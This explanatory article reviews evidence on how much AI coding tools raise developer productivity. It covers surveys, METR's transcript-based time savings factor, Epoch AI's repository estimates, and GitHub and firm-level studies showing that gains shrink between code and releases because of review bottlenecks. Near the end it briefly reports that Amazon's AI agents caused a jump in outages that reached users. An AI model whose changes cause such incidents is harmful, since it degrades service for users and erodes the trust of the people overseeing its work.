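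About two-thirds of respondents gave at least one answer that looked wrong, but METR removed only ten of the original 359. The most common problem was a breakdown of working time that added up to 150% or more.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and forecast 2.5× for March 2027. Developers in METR's first trial also believed they were gaining roughly 1.3× in early 2025, but AI was slowing them down. The survey respondents did different work, so their 2025 estimate may be right, but its agreement with the trial developers' estimate is not evidence that it is.

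### Who answers, and what they can show for it

The survey's response rate was 2% among the people METR emailed and much higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. People who have thought a lot about AI, or have unusual views on it, may be more willing to finish a long survey about it, so the medians may not hold for engineers in general.

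METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They know that the time savings people believed they had in the 2025 trial differed from those measured, and METR tentatively thinks this made their answers more accurate. It may instead have made them too cautious, or AI may be less useful for their work.

METR then looked closely at the seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR is confident that both overstated the gain. Two others described AI agents doing things that METR doubts they can do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount, though METR suspects that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge. Seven extreme cases don't show that typical answers are inflated, and METR considers the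 averages plausible. But the check takes little effort, and anyone running a survey inside a company could do it for a random sample of respondents, since the employer can see everyone's work.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

In 2025, Anthropic's staff said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Any estimate that multiplies the number of tasks by the time each would have taken by hand includes this extra work, so it can overstate the time saved. If the 27% refers to hours of manual work, and the extra work is worth nothing, an apparent 4× gain on Claude-assisted work shrinks to 2.9×.

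The extra work usually has some value, though. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so it did not save the company four years of an engineer's time. The fixes did make Anthropic's service more reliable, but the four-year estimate is a poor measure of what that is worth.

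In March 2026, the company asked 130 members of its research teams how much more output they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its newest model, than they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI. The median answer was about 4×.

That restriction should exclude projects people take up only because of AI, so the poll comes closer than most to measuring uplift on old tasks. Uplift on old tasks should normally be the smallest of the three kinds, yet 4× is more than METR's respondents reported even for speed. Anthropic's researchers may really have gained more, since they had a stronger model than many of METR's respondents and unusually good access to it. They may also have overlooked the restriction. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, including those they would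 have skipped without AI. Researchers could also have interpreted "output" differently, for example as lines of code or as finished experiments.

Anthropic expects that the true gain was "somewhat lower", but does not estimate by how much. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate the gain. The poll is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's researchers feel much more productive, but it can't show whether the gain was, for example, 2× or 3×.

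### Hours saved per week

DX and the software company Atlassian ask developers how many hours they save, and the results look far more modest than a 3× gain in speed. In DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), developers reported saving an average of 3.9 hours a week in the first quarter of 2026, and those who used AI every day reported 4.72. In a 40-hour week, saving 3.9 hours is a speedup of about 1.1×. A developer who did all her work three times as fast would finish in 40 hours what would otherwise take her 120, saving 80 hours a week, but hardly anyone would think of answering "80" to a question about a 40-hour week.

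The difference also reflects who answered the surveys. DX surveys developers at more than 500 companies that pay for its platform, while METR's respondents included many heavy users of agents. DX acknowledges that self-reported savings can be biased and that its clients may not be typical.

The same DX report gives the share of AI-written code as 24% in the last quarter of 2025, 34% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52% in the second. The first two figures are higher than DX's earlier ones for the same quarters, and the revised series makes the growth in time saved look even smaller beside the growth in AI-written code. DX expected its heaviest users to save six hours or more by the second quarter of 2026.

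In Atlassian's figures, by contrast, the share of developers who saved ten or more hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) gives 25% for 2026.

The 68% comes from Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), which groups developers into five bands by how many hours a week they said generative AI saved them on manual tasks.

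| Hours saved per week | Share of developers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | 1% |
| 4–10 | 31% |
| 11–20 | 46% |
| 21–30 | 19% |
| More than 30 | 3% |

The top three bands add up to 68%. Even if everyone saved only the minimum for their band, the average would be about 11 hours a week. DX's clients reported about four hours at around the same time, and most of the developers surveyed at BNY Mellon said Copilot saved them less than one. Part of the gap may come from people who had never counted their hours choosing the middle option, 11 to 20 hours, because it looked normal.

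Atlassian surveyed 3,500 people in six countries in March 2025, half of them managers, and more than 1,100 practitioners and about 400 leaders in 2026. The smaller share of managers probably doesn't explain the drop, because Atlassian reported managers' answers separately in 2025, and 70% of them said their teams saved that much. Chance can't explain a drop of more than 40 percentage points in samples this large either. Different recruitment or a different question could explain it, but Inside IT does not give the wording for 2026.

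Atlassian had already changed its question between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it asked developers how much AI tools improved productivity. Thirty per cent answered "not at all" and 32% "slightly". The other 38% reported at least a moderate improvement. In 2025 it asked a different question, and 99% reported saving at least four hours. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* nevertheless describes the 38% as the share who saved any time in 2024, and compares it with the 99%.

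The 2025 result is thus the outlier, and the fall to 26% is weak evidence that AI tools now save less time than they did. In the 2026 survey, 87% of practitioners still agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster. Inside IT reports that 72% see more friction in the development process than before AI, and 65% spend extra effort reviewing AI code. InfoQ reports that 28% see noticeably *less* friction. The 72% and 28% add up to 100%, so the 72% may include people who noticed no change.

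DX sells software for measuring developer productivity, and Atlassian sells an AI coding tool called Rovo Dev and software for organising a team's work. Atlassian has bought DX, so the two are no longer independent sources. Their commercial interests favour both high and low figures, because large savings help to sell a coding tool, while small savings and a lot of friction help to sell software that measures or removes the friction.

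### From session logs to a time savings factor

Coding agents keep a transcript of every session, including the developer's messages and the code the agent changed. METR estimated how much time Claude Code had saved seven of its technical staff, using 5,305 transcripts of their sessions from January 2026. The method has four steps.

1. An AI model, GPT-4o, shortens each transcript by summarising what the agent did, but keeps the code changes in full.
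2. A second model, GPT-5, acts as a judge. It works out which of the user's requests succeeded and estimates how long an experienced engineer who knows the project would need to produce the same results by hand.
3. A program adds up the person's active time that day from the ten-minute windows described earlier.
4. Dividing the estimated time by hand by the active time gives that day's time savings factor.

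The judge counts failed or abandoned work as zero hours. Setting up the agent also counts as zero, because nobody would do that without one. The judge ignores time the agent spends fixing its own trivial mistakes or explaining code it has just written. But the person's time on failed attempts still counts as active time, so her factor for the day rightly goes down if she spends an hour on a request that produces nothing.

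The seven people's factors differed widely. In the table, the last column multiplies the factor by the hours, so it is only approximate.

| Staff member | Active hours per day with Claude Code | Days | Time savings factor | Implied hours by hand per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 26 | 11.6× | 132 |
| B | 4.1 | 19 | 6.3× | 26 |
| C | 3.9 | 18 | 5.1× | 20 |
| D | 2.0 | 11 | 3.9× | 8 |
| E | 3.0 | 20 | 3.3× | 10 |
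| F | 3.2 | 20 | 3.2× | 10 |
| G | 1.3 | 11 | 2.1× | 3 |

After allowing for day-to-day variation, METR gives the range as about 1.5× to 13×. Staff member A supposedly did the equivalent of 132 hours of manual work a day, or more than a year and a half of full-time work in 26 days. Because A's hours dominate any total, pooling everyone's hours gives a factor of about 8×, while the median for the seven people was 3.9×. A company that publishes a single figure for its staff should therefore say whether it describes the typical person or pools everyone's hours.

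### How well the judge estimates

METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 made by people. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken by hand, and another estimated eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, but sometimes further off.

The judge's estimates and the human estimates had a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, which means the judge can mostly distinguish long jobs from short ones. This does not show that the hours are right, because a judge that doubled every estimate would have the same correlation. In most of the 34 cases, the judge's estimate was longer than the person's. The human estimates are also guesses, since nobody did the work by hand afterward. METR did not separately test whether the judge can distinguish successful requests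 from failed ones.

Several staff members also estimated at the end of a working day how many times faster Claude Code had made them. Every estimate was below the factor that METR calculated for that person, and most were below the factor's 90% confidence interval. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, so calculated factors that are even higher than people's own estimates are suspect.

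### Why the result is a soft upper limit

METR calls the factor a soft upper limit on how much more productive each person became. Some of the work, like the "Cadillac tasks" described earlier, would never have been worth doing by hand. People also use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and the transcripts don't cover the rest of their day. Staff tend to specialise, so they would have finished their own tasks sooner than the general engineer whose time the judge estimates.

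Other problems come from the transcripts. If someone gives up and closes a session without complaint, the judge tends to count the session as a success. The judge also scores each session separately, so it may count work as successful even if the person undid it an hour later or redid it from scratch.

The active time can also be too short, because the windows can miss time spent only reading. In one of A's sessions, A typed two messages and the agent compared 23 software tools against a list of requirements. The judge estimated that this would take 785 minutes by hand. The factor for the session was 196×, which implies that A spent four minutes on it.

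The limit is soft because some errors make the estimate too low. A window counts as ten minutes even if the person typed one short message and went back to other work. METR's transcripts also leave out chatbots and other coding tools. Someone who saved even more time with those tools could have a higher overall gain than their Claude Code factor, although METR thinks this is unlikely for its own staff.

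### Working through one day's log

A developer who works an eight-hour day has five sessions with an agent. The figures here are invented, but the rules are METR's.

| Session | Ten-minute windows with a message | Estimated time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a filter to the search page | 6 | 4 h |
| Repairs a broken test | 2 | 1 h |
| Builds a dashboard of user statistics | 4 | 5 h |
| Tries to speed up a database query and gives up | 5 | 0 h |
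| Changes the agent's settings | 1 | 0 h |
| Whole day | 15 (2.5 h) | 10 h |

The windows add up to 18, but in three of them she typed to two agents, so the total is 15. Her time savings factor is

10 ÷ 2.5 = 4×

The dashboard accounts for half of the hours by hand. She says that she would have spent at most one hour on it without AI, so it should count as one hour instead of five. The time she spent on it with AI stays in the calculation, because she really did spend it. That gives

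(4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 2.5 = 2.4×

She spent the other 5.5 hours in meetings, reviewing colleagues' code and writing some of her own by hand. Those hours would have been the same without AI, so they belong on both sides:

(6 + 5.5) ÷ 8 = 1.4×

The same log therefore gives 4× for the work she did with the agent and about 1.4× for her whole day. Without the correction for the dashboard, the day's figure would be 1.9×, which is her uplift on new tasks. The correction brings the day's figure closer to her uplift in value.

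Amdahl's formula uses the share of time each activity took *before* AI, but a log records how she divides her time now, so it would be a mistake to put these numbers into it. If she treated her 2.5 hours as 31% of the old day, a fourfold speedup in that work would appear to make her 1.3× faster overall instead of 1.9×.

The uncertainty in the judge's estimates carries over to the final figure. The gain for the day falls to 1.1× if the search filter and the test would have taken half as long as the judge estimated, and rises to 2.1× if they would have taken twice as long.

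Adjusting for the rest of the day changes METR's results a good deal. If staff members D and G each worked eight hours a day and gained nothing outside Claude Code, D's factor of 3.9× would fall to about 1.7× for the whole day, and G's 2.1× would fall to 1.2×. Both figures still include work that D and G might not have done by hand. A was active for more than 11 hours a day, which leaves almost no other time to lower the average, so A's estimate depends almost entirely on what those 132 hours of manual work were worth.

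### Estimating from outside a company

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, adapted METR's method to study OpenAI, whose transcripts it could not see. OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository, so anyone can read the merged code. Epoch AI collected 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on 41 contributors with permission to change the main code.

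Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each pull request by hand, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It divided those hours evenly among the days when the contributor made commits for that request, then totaled each person's hours per day.

The repository does not show how long anyone worked, so Epoch AI could not calculate a time savings factor. Instead, it counted the days on which one person produced more code than one engineer could write by hand in 24 hours.

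| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI highlights the rise from 2% to 8% over a year, but the 2% represents just two days. The later quarters are more informative. The share stayed at around 1% in the second half of 2025 and then grew quickly in 2026. Even in the latest quarter, the work done on three-quarters of the days would have taken less than 12 hours manually.

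The level is much less certain than the trend. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If all three models estimate twice the true time, a "24-hour" day is really 12 hours of work, which is exhausting but possible. That error would affect every quarter about equally, so it could not produce the rise by itself. However, a change in the code could produce it, because the models estimate the time needed to write exactly the code that was merged. If the AI began to write longer code for the same function, the estimates would probably go up.

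When Epoch AI gave the models more time to reason about 20 of the pull requests, the typical estimate changed by only about 10%. Access to the full code made no further difference. These tests show that the estimates are stable, but not that they are accurate, because models can repeat the same error consistently. METR's comparison with human estimates doesn't establish their accuracy either, because METR's judge read whole transcripts, while Epoch AI gave its models only code changes and short descriptions. Epoch AI regards its figures as an upper bound on the time saved.

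### How to calibrate the estimates

METR believes its transcript method can distinguish gains of 1×, 10× and 100×. That is precise enough to reject an extravagant claim, but not to decide whether a team has become 1.5 or 2 times as productive. Surveys are no more precise. They tend to show larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the tools were better. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that measured both perceived and actual time savings for the same people.

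Companies could at least make their surveys comparable. METR suggests that AI developers ask their own staff its value questions, with enough respondents to give a reliable median. Some of Anthropic's earlier polls had fewer than 20 respondents. METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. In March 2027 it could ask whether they have reached the 2.5× they predicted. People could still be wrong by the same amount each time, so their answers also need to be compared with measured times.

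The most direct way to test a judge's time estimates is to compare them with the hours people take to do the same work by hand. A company could pick jobs at random before anyone starts them, assign them to engineers who work without AI, and record the hours. The judge would then estimate the time from the finished code, without seeing the records. Developers should not choose the jobs themselves, because they would probably leave out the ones they least want to do by hand, as developers did in METR's second trial.

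The number of jobs depends on how precisely the company wants to know the judge's average error. If individual estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.5, which is about what METR found, the standard error on a logarithmic scale is

standard error = ln(2.5) ÷ √(number of jobs)

With 34 jobs, the company would know the average error to within about 36%. Narrowing that to 10% would take around 360 jobs. At three hours each, those jobs would take more than 1,000 hours of manual work, and the company would have to repeat at least part of it whenever the judge or the kind of work changed.

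METR also proposes testing the method in a randomised trial. Researchers would calculate a time savings factor from the transcripts of the tasks done with AI, then compare it with the time difference the trial measured. If the transcripts gave 4× and the trial 2×, researchers could halve later transcript estimates for similar people and tasks. The trial would need developers who agree to do half of their tasks without AI, but it could be small and run only occasionally. Transcripts would cover everyone else's work between trials.

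## Checking whether faster coding becomes released software

Users benefit from faster coding only once the new code has been reviewed, tested and released. Suppose a change takes two days to write, waits three days for a reviewer, spends a day in testing and then waits nine days for the next release. If AI makes the writing four times as fast, the change is ready for release a day and a half earlier, but users still receive it on the same day unless it makes an earlier release.

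Review can also limit how much a team delivers. Say a team's developers write ten pull requests a week, as many as its reviewers can handle. With AI they write 13. The team still merges ten, and the queue grows by three a week. After ten weeks, 30 pull requests are waiting, and a new one waits three weeks. A manager who counts pull requests opened will see a 30% gain, one who counts merges will see no change, and one who times the wait will see a slowdown.

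### Pull requests as a unit of output

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combines the best-known field trials of AI coding tools, three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at three firms. Developers with access to Copilot's autocomplete completed about 26% more pull requests.

But AI can change how much code developers put into a pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026. Counting pull requests there understates the growth in code, but it would overstate the growth at a company where developers use AI to split their work into smaller pieces.

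Even if pull requests stay the same size, they don't show whether the changes reached users or were worth making. Two members of Cui's team therefore went on to measure the later stages.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who adopted an AI tool between 2022 and 2025. They identified Copilot users from Microsoft's internal records, Claude Code users by a settings file in their projects, and users of autonomous agents by the account names and labels the agents leave on pull requests. They compared each adopter with a matched developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier.

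The table gives the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial rush of experimenting had passed. "Projects" are the separate code repositories a developer contributed to in a week.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
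| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

The rows add up to the study's headline figures of about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These totals combine different people, since the autocomplete figures describe developers who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures describe developers who adopted in 2025. The total for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, because their contribution to a release is hard to isolate. The gap is still very large when the commit total leaves them out too, with about 145% more commits against 30% more releases.

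The percentages are averages across developers, so they don't show how much total output grew. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, their average increase is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. This matters because the least active quarter of developers gained most from interactive agents, making 217% more commits, while the most active quarter made 62% more. The figures for releases cover only developers who had made a release shortly before adopting, a much smaller group. Demirer and colleagues checked whether such differences could explain why the gains shrank from stage to stage, and found that they shrank among both more and less active developers.

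The results also differed by tool. Claude Code users made 199% more commits and 29% more releases. Codex users made 94% more commits outside the agent's own pull requests, but their releases hardly changed. The study can't show whether Claude Code is the better tool or attracted developers who would have gained more from any tool.

The GitHub study found an 11% rise in pull requests with autocomplete, compared with 26% in Cui's trials. Demirer and colleagues regard their autocomplete estimates as consistent with the trials, and their 36% rise in commits is close to 26%, but the trials counted pull requests. The difference in pull requests may come from the developers or from the kinds of project they worked on.

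### A model of the shrinking gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, such as checking and coordinating. They use the CES function described earlier. If everything else stays the same, a gain passes from one stage to the next according to

gain at this stage = [θ × (gain at the previous stage)^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

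Gains are expressed as multiples here, so 228% more lines is a gain of 3.28. θ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and the further effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. With the observed gain in lines as its input, the formula gives the following results.

| Stage | Predicted gain | Observed gain |
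|---|---|---|
| Lines | (starting value) | 3.28× |
| Files | 1.54× | 1.51× |
| Commits | 1.30× | 1.36× |
| Pull requests | 1.19× | 1.11× |
| Projects | 1.13× | 1.14× |
| Releases | 1.09× | 1.10× |

An elasticity of 0.25 is very low, so extra code can hardly make up for a lack of review and other later work. Most of the gain disappears at the first step. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise files by only 59% and releases by about 9%, practically the same increase in releases as predicted for autocomplete.

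If interactive agents had sped up only the writing of code, the formula would predict 58% more files changed and 9% more releases. Developers using them actually changed 187% more files and made 20% more releases, so agents seem to help at later stages too. Autonomous agents open pull requests themselves, which would explain why their effect on pull requests is larger than their effect on commits. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over more of these stages.

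The elasticity is a rough estimate. It is based on five observed gains from one kind of tool, and the model assumes that σ and θ are the same at every stage. The model also holds human effort fixed, although a developer who spends less time typing could spend more time reviewing. The estimate also depends on the units used to measure output. If a project publishes a release every month regardless of how much is in it, the number of releases can't rise, and the fixed schedule will appear in the model as a bottleneck.

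### More apps, but no more use

To find out whether more software reached the public, Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces.

| Marketplace | New programs per month before | New programs per month by spring or mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025, after years of decline) | about 60,000 |
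| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 |
| SourceForge | | no acceleration |

They then estimated the total use of each month's new programs in their first three months, using ratings on Apple's store and downloads on Google's two stores. Total use did not rise on any of the three stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and on Chrome's store the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

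Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users, and they rule out that people are switching to new apps that suit them better. The second conclusion seems too strong for Apple's store. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. Some of the new apps may well be useful to a small audience.

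Flat use could mean that the additional apps are poor, or that people have limited attention and can't find the good ones. The data can't be used to tell which. Three months is also a short time for an app to gain users, and the marketplaces don't include software that companies build for themselves or sell to other companies.

### Finished work at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton studied the companies missing from the GitHub data. They used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover about 300 million events and 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026, and include code, calendars, the AI tools each firm used and the issues its engineers finished.

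Chen and Stratton applied the difference-in-differences method to firms that adopted the tools at different times or not at all. Before a firm buys such a tool, it usually goes through security checks, legal approval and a small pilot. They argue that the length of this process has little to do with how fast the firm is growing, which makes the comparison fairer than one between keen and reluctant developers.

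| Outcome | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (could be chance) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (could be chance) | +23% |
| Issues finished | small rise (could be chance) | small rise (could be chance) |
| Whole projects or features finished | small rise (could be chance) | small rise (could be chance) |

An issue counts as finished once the work is in production, so finished issues are much closer than pull requests to what users receive. For agents, the data rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, but they are compatible with a 10% rise, which would be very valuable to a company with 500 engineers.

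The increases in code are smaller than on GitHub partly because the study measures whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools. But this can't explain the gap between code and finished issues, since both figures cover the same firms.

A firm could also use faster coding to do the same work with fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but their estimate for engineers is less precise and can't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. Output per engineer may therefore have risen somewhat more than output per firm.

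These figures come from the 4 August 2026 version of the paper. Chen and Stratton revised it on 14 November, with 655 firms, 720,542 engineers and data up to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). Woodruff, who writes about software development, takes the revision as further evidence that review is the bottleneck.

### Waiting for review

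Chen and Stratton attribute the missing gain from agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. One junior engineer they interviewed could produce commits quickly but needed approval from one senior colleague, who looked at the work about once a week. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, recounts this interview. It also reports, citing the paper, that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed about the same.

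If so, the problem may be the quality of the drafts as well as their number. More reviewers would shorten the queue, but each pull request would still need the additional corrections. Pipeline Mag suggests that firms may also have tightened their approval rules after outages. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Amazon's retail division began requiring senior approval for junior engineers' AI-assisted changes after its own AI agents caused a jump in outages. Any delay from such rules would still be an indirect result of using AI.

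He and colleagues give the most detailed account of review at a single company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Around early 2025 | April 2026 or late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests | 1× | 3.1× |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1× | 1.5× |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1× | 2× |
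| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company slightly more than doubled its pull requests per developer, but partly by having people review less of the code. The total number of pull requests tripled, and people still approved about half of them without comment.

He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge, and 22% longer from the first commit to the end. They received 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so the delay at this company seems to come more from busy or careful reviewers than from code that needed repeated correction.

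The 20% probably understates the effect on the company, because a comparison within the same month misses any delay that the volume of AI-written code adds equally to every pull request. But AI-written changes may be harder to review for reasons other than their size, and the comparison relies on the company's own labels for which changes were AI-written.

Figures from companies that sell tools for managing software teams are often more dramatic. *Vibe Coding*, a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), cites a 441% increase in review time from one such source. Larridin cites LinearB's finding that teams merged 32.7% of AI-generated pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of manual ones, but at the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests were as likely to be merged as others. A low merge rate doesn't necessarily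 mean that a lot of human work was wasted, because starting an agent on a task takes little effort and developers may start many attempts they don't expect to keep.

CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing, analysed 28 million runs of its service. O'Reilly reports that activity rose by 59%, while activity on the main branch fell by 7% for the median team. The first figure is an average across teams and the second is a median, so a few very active teams could account for much of the difference. Comparing both kinds of activity within the same teams would be more informative.

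### Is the code harder to maintain?

Code that passes review can still take extra time later, when somebody else has to change it. Borg and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, people added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

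The experiment found no sign that AI-assisted code is generally harder to maintain. The new participants took about as long to extend code written with AI as code written without it, and their additions were of similar quality. When the original developers were regular AI users, their AI-assisted code may have been slightly easier to maintain, but this estimate is very uncertain.

Random assignment in the second phase made the new participants comparable, but not the developers who had written the original code. If the better of them happened to use AI, their skill could have hidden a fault in the tool. The researchers scored quality partly with CodeHealth, a measure sold by the lead author's employer, but the completion times don't depend on it. More importantly, the experiment took place in late 2024 with assistants, not agents, and each participant extended one fairly small program. A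 company whose agents add thousands of lines a week could have problems that this experiment could not detect, such as code that nobody there has read.

He and colleagues looked for such problems over a longer period. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly as AI use grew. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for new features, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Undoing a change is drastic, so how often it happens is a poor indicator of small defects or code that is becoming hard to understand. The results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely but do not rule out a gradual decline.

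When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's paper with data on 500 companies, it said that code quality did not seem to be suffering. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found that agents led to more revisions during review. Both could be true if reviewers catch most of the additional mistakes before the code is merged. Poorer drafts would then take more time to review.

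Evidence on bugs and incidents after release is weaker. CircleCI reports that the share of successful builds fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years, but a failed build usually stops a fault before users see it. The outages at Amazon did reach users, and The Pragmatic Engineer describes an annoying fault on Anthropic's website that paying customers ran into and nobody at the company had noticed. These cases show that AI-assisted work can cause incidents, but they don't show how often it does so compared with work by hand. That comparison would require counts of incidents per release, before and after adoption, from firms that did not choose to publish their own figures.

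### What else could explain the gap

People who adopt AI tools differ from those who don't, and they may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two products that contain no AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a 23% rise. Docker may itself be useful, so 23% is a cautious upper limit on how much of the 109% rise for interactive agents could come from timing. The same problem affects vendor figures, such as those from GitClear, which sells code analysis. It found that heavy AI users wrote about four times as much code and delivered about 12% more value. According to *Agentic Code Review*, GitClear acknowledges that part of the 12% arose because stronger developers were more likely to use AI heavily.

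But if adopters are simply more productive, they should produce more at every stage. Selection makes it hard to know whether releases rose by 20%, but it doesn't readily explain why lines rose by so much more.

Public code may also be a poor guide to company code. Demirer and colleagues checked their public data against GitHub's internal records and found that it identified only 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent, though these people did 73% of their agent work in public. Volunteers may care less than companies do about publishing regular releases. Chen and Stratton's study is the best evidence against this objection, because it covers private work at hundreds of firms and finds the same pattern.

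The most serious objection to counting releases is that each one may contain more than it used to. With interactive agents, pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%, so a typical release may now include over a third more pull requests. Counting releases would also miss a real gain in the many projects that publish on a schedule, as with the pandas repair that waited ten months for version 3.0. Counting lines of code can overstate the gain, and the true increase in useful software probably lies between the two measures.

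Chen and Stratton checked whether issues had become bigger by training a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The predicted time did not change after firms adopted AI, so the issues don't seem to have grown. However, the program can only use what is recorded about an issue. If "add a search page" now produces a page with filters and thorough tests, the issue may look the same while users receive more. Still, such unrecorded improvements would have to be large and widespread to turn a gain of at most 12% into one of 30%.

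Organisations may also need time to adjust. The company studied by He and colleagues approached its target only in the tenth month. Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then rose further as she used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use had raised output per developer to about 1.5 times its former level by April 2026. Output rose to 2.1 times its former level in total, but part of that increase happened to all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of that part was also due to AI.

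Demirer et al. attribute the growth in gains mainly to better models rather than practice. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect stayed fairly level for months and rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. He et al. found no additional gain for AI users after any new model. The two results conflict less than they seem to because the studies used different comparisons. He et al. compared AI users with colleagues in the same month, so their estimate excludes any improvement that reached the whole company, for example through better automated review. By then they also had very few colleagues without AI to compare with. Demirer et al. compared developers with others from a year earlier, so their estimate includes such improvements, along with anything else that changed in that year.

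Under either explanation, the gap could narrow. Of these studies, only Chen and Stratton's November revision has data from after May 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

AI may also ease the review bottleneck. Atlassian says its product Rovo Dev cut the time the company's own pull requests take by 45%, or more than a day, by reviewing each one first. Atlassian sells the tool and names no comparison group. At He and colleagues' company, automated review and approval helped handle three times as many pull requests, but total time from first commit to merge still went up. Automated review helps if it finds the faults that people would have found, but if it mainly lets people stop looking, any harm will appear later than the time savings.

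The age of the code may matter as much as the stage. Michels and colleagues suggest that AI saves time on new code and little or none on mature code, which would explain much of the disagreement between studies. Data from He and colleagues fit this idea. Adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

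### Measuring every stage in one company

A company can look for its own bottleneck by comparing the same teams before and after they adopt a tool. The figures below are invented.

| Per month | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 200 | 300 | 1.50 |
| Pull requests merged | 180 | 240 | 1.33 |
| Planned issues finished | 60 | 69 | 1.15 |
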